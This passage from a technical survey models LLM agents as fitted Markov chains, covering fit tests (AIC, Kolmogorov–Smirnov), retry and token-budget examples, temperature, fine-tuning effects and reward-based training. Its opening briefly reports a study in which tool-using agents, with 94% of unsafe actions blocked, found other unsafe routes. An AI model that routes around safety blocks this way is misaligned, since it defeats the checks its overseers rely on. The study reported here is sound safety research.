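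These guarantees also assume that the chosen facts contain everything that matters for the future. If they don't, more runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong chain. A chain learned from unmonitored runs also doesn't show what the agent will do after an intervention. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of tool-using agents in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey gives seven of the field's nine main claims its lowest rating for certainty.

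### Testing whether the last step is enough

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes a check to run before relying on such a chain. Its "agent Markov chain" has intermediate states and two final states, success and failure. A program groups the steps of recorded runs into states by features such as the tool used or an error code, then estimates the transition probabilities from transition counts.

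Two tests then check how well the chain fits the data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares how long successful runs take with what the chain predicts. The other test compares the chain with a more complex one, in which the next state depends on the last two states. The complex chain always fits the data at least as well, so the Akaike information criterion (AIC) penalizes it for its additional parameters. With five intermediate states, the simple chain has 30 free probabilities and the complex one has 150. The complex chain has the better AIC only if it raises the natural logarithm of the data's probability by more than 120, the number of additional parameters.

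On 30 artificial data sets generated by a true Markov chain, AIC and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test both accepted the fit every time. On 15 data sets in which the next state depended on the last two, AIC rejected the simple chain every time, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test never did. A chain can therefore predict completion times well and still misrepresent how the agent behaves.

AIC can also miss dependence on earlier steps. An agent may read an instruction, take ten routine steps and only then act on it. A test that looks back two steps cannot detect the instruction's effect, because those steps contain no trace of it.

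The test can also lose power when there are many states. With 40 intermediate states, the more complex chain has about 64,000 additional parameters if every pair of states is counted. In 300 runs of 50 steps each, no pattern of memory, however strong, could raise the log-likelihood enough to outweigh the penalty for those parameters.

All the data in these tests were artificial. In the final test, the program fitted chains to half of the runs from seven simulated agent frameworks and predicted the share of the other half that would succeed within a given number of steps. The predictions were off by at most 5.3 percentage points. However, the simulated agents were Markov chains, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* states that the result does not show that real agents' traces are Markov.

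If the labels are not enough, a program can also learn some memory from the data. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to label each action and its result, then applies Alergia, the algorithm that Lexpop uses to extract controllers. Situations with the same label can then become separate states. But *ATLAS* learned each chain from only 20 runs, which is enough to detect little more than large differences.

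### Settings that act like parameters

Once a chain passes its tests, its derivatives show which transitions matter most. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* computes them with the same formula as for pMCs and recommends them as a quick way to find changes worth testing, such as adding a fallback for a tool that often fails. But the probabilities in a fitted chain are measurements, so a designer can change one only through a control that affects it.

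Some controls are in the program around the language model, and these behave much like the parameters of a pMC:

| Setting | Effect on the chain |
|---|---|
| Probability of sending a task to a larger model | Appears directly as p and 1 − p |
| Probability of retrying or escalating after a failure | Appears directly at every failure |
| Number of tokens for reasoning or for the answer | Changes the chance of success along a curve that someone has to measure |
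| Sampling temperature | Changes every token probability at once |

Suppose a small model solves 60% of tasks at the first attempt, at a cost of 1. After a failure, the program tries the small model again with probability r and otherwise calls a larger model, which costs 10 and succeeds 90% of the time. If every attempt by the small model succeeds with probability 0.6 regardless of earlier failures, the expected cost is

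(5 − 4r) / (1 − 0.4r).

This falls from 5 at r = 0 to 1.67 at r = 1, while the chance of success rises from 96% to 100%. A synthesis tool would therefore set r = 1, which means retrying forever.

The same first-attempt results could come from a model that always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the other 40%. Retrying would then be useless. For r below 1, the expected cost is 4.6 + 0.4/(1 − r), which is lowest at r = 0. At r = 1, the agent never finishes 40% of the tasks. The difficulty of the task is hidden, like the room in the two-room problem. Logs of first attempts can't reveal the mistake, but logs that include retries would, because no retry would ever succeed.

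*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves more generally that if attempts share a hidden condition, the chance that at least one succeeds is never higher than the formula for independent attempts gives. Here the formula gives 97% for four attempts, but the true figure is 60%.

Token budgets are the subject of Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*. They consider several language-model agents that work one after another, each of which has to succeed. An agent that may write L tokens gives an acceptable answer with a probability proportional to 1 − exp(−βL), where β describes how quickly longer answers improve its work. Limits on time and on cost both reduce to a limit on the total number of tokens. The best allocation gives each agent

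L = (1/β) · ln(1 + β/θ)

tokens, with θ chosen so that the total fits the budget. At this point, one more token would raise the logarithm of the workflow's reliability equally for every agent.

In their example, five agents with β between 0.0005 and 0.003 share 12,000 tokens. The formula gives about 4,200 to the agent that improves most slowly and about 1,300 to the one that improves fastest. Leaving aside the effect of reasoning, which Yang and Zhu hold fixed, the workflow then succeeds 74% of the time, compared with 61% with an equal split. The problem has a single optimum, so a search cannot stop at a worse local one.

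The weak point is the model of reliability, in which Yang and Zhu assume the shape of the curve instead of measuring it and assume that agents fail independently. Their formula for two agents that take turns over several rounds also requires both to be right in every round, so if each is right 90% of the time, three rounds succeed only 53% of the time. But designers usually add rounds so that agents can correct earlier mistakes. A pMC could represent these corrections as transitions from a faulty draft back to a good one.

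Temperature is a single number that affects every token. The program divides the model's scores by it before applying softmax. If one token scores 2 points more than the only alternative, its probability is 88% at temperature 1, 73% at temperature 2 and 99.995% at temperature 0.2. In the 14-state model of Zekri and colleagues, the influence of the starting text faded after 300 steps at temperature 1 and after 30 at temperature 2. A designer can estimate the derivative with respect to temperature from sampled runs, using only the scores the model already computes.

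### What a change in the weights does to a fitted chain

The weights have no such fixed place in the chain. Suppose a coding agent has the abstract state "edited", and half of its edits are correct and pass the tests. The fitted chain moves from "edited" to "passed" with probability 0.5, so it predicts that making the agent edit sooner will make it succeed sooner. But if training makes the agent edit before it understands the problem, perhaps only 30% of its edits will be correct. The transition probability then falls to 0.3, even though the agent behaves the same way after an edit as it did before training.

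A fitted probability is an average over all the contexts that share a label. Changing the weights changes both the model's choices in each context and which contexts occur. As in the lamp example, there may also be no weights that produce the combination of probabilities found by synthesis on the chain.

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, measured how much such a chain can change. They recorded language models' internal activations at the end of each sentence while the models solved problems step by step, and fitted a statistical model that switches between a few hidden states. They compared four language models with versions fine-tuned for reasoning. In the table, the effective number of states accounts for how often each state occurs. The distance from random switching is 0 when each state is equally likely to be followed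 by any state.

| Model | States before | States after | Distance from random switching before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 4.60 | 4.65 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 2.60 | 5.30 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Qwen, 14B | 3.00 | 5.80 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Qwen, 32B | 5.25 | 5.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The transitions changed in all four pairs. In two of them, the number of states also roughly doubled, so the old chain does not have the right states for the new model. The numbers varied considerably between data sets and repetitions, and they describe internal activations during reasoning, not an agent's actions. Three of the fine-tuned models had also been trained on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation. Labels based on tools are more stable because the software fixes the list of tools, but their probabilities can still shift, as in the coding example.

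### Training on outcomes that a program can check

Developers avoid these problems by computing the gradient from the agent's actual runs. Harrasse and colleagues write that fine-tuning for reasoning typically combines learning from examples, distillation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the outcome of each run, for instance by comparing an answer with the known solution. The reward is 1 if the run passes and 0 if it fails.

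The log-derivative estimator works for language-model agents as it does for other policies. Each token counts as an action. Tool outputs and web pages belong to the environment, so their probabilities drop out of the gradient.

Suppose the agent attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice. With the average reward of 0.25 as the baseline, every token in the two successful runs gets a weight of 0.75, and every token in the other six gets −0.25. If all eight attempts fail, which happens 92% of the time at a success rate of 1%, the task contributes nothing to the gradient.

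According to several studies that Harrasse and colleagues cite, this training mainly shifts probability towards solutions that the original model could already produce. The trained model usually does better with few attempts per problem, but with many attempts the original can match or beat it. Another study they cite found that the training acts mostly on tokens where the model is uncertain, at forks in its reasoning. This resembles searching for better parameter values in a pMC with a fixed graph, except that the gradients are estimated from samples and the same weights affect all the forks.

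A fitted chain could improve the sampled gradient without replacing it. Its estimate of the chance of success from each abstract state can serve as a baseline that changes during the run. If a step takes the agent from a state with an estimated 30% chance of success to one with 60%, that step can receive its own credit instead of the same credit as thousands of other tokens. As with any critic, the chain's estimates should not replace the final reward, because their errors would then distort the gradient.

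The works discussed here use fitted chains to influence agents in other ways. ProbGuard adds warnings to the prompt. Harrasse and colleagues estimate how strongly each hidden state is associated with wrong answers and use this, among other signals, to choose which of four partial solutions to continue. In 11 of 12 tests, their method was more accurate than a standard method that samples several complete solutions and compares their answers. The average gain over all 12 tests was 4.5 percentage points. They also steered a base model's activations towards the transitions of its fine-tuned version, without changing the base model's weights, which helped it solve some problems it had consistently failed.

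Lopez-Miguel and colleagues come closest to passing on a whole strategy. They learned chains from a stronger model's runs on twelve computer security tasks, then used the chains to write hints that they added to a smaller model's prompt without changing its weights. With the best of four kinds of hints, the smaller model succeeded in 17 of 60 attempts, up from 3 without hints. The other three kinds produced one to five successes. The result doesn't show how much the chains' probabilities contributed, because the smaller model worked on the same tasks that the chains came from and the stored material included the stronger model's frequent commands.
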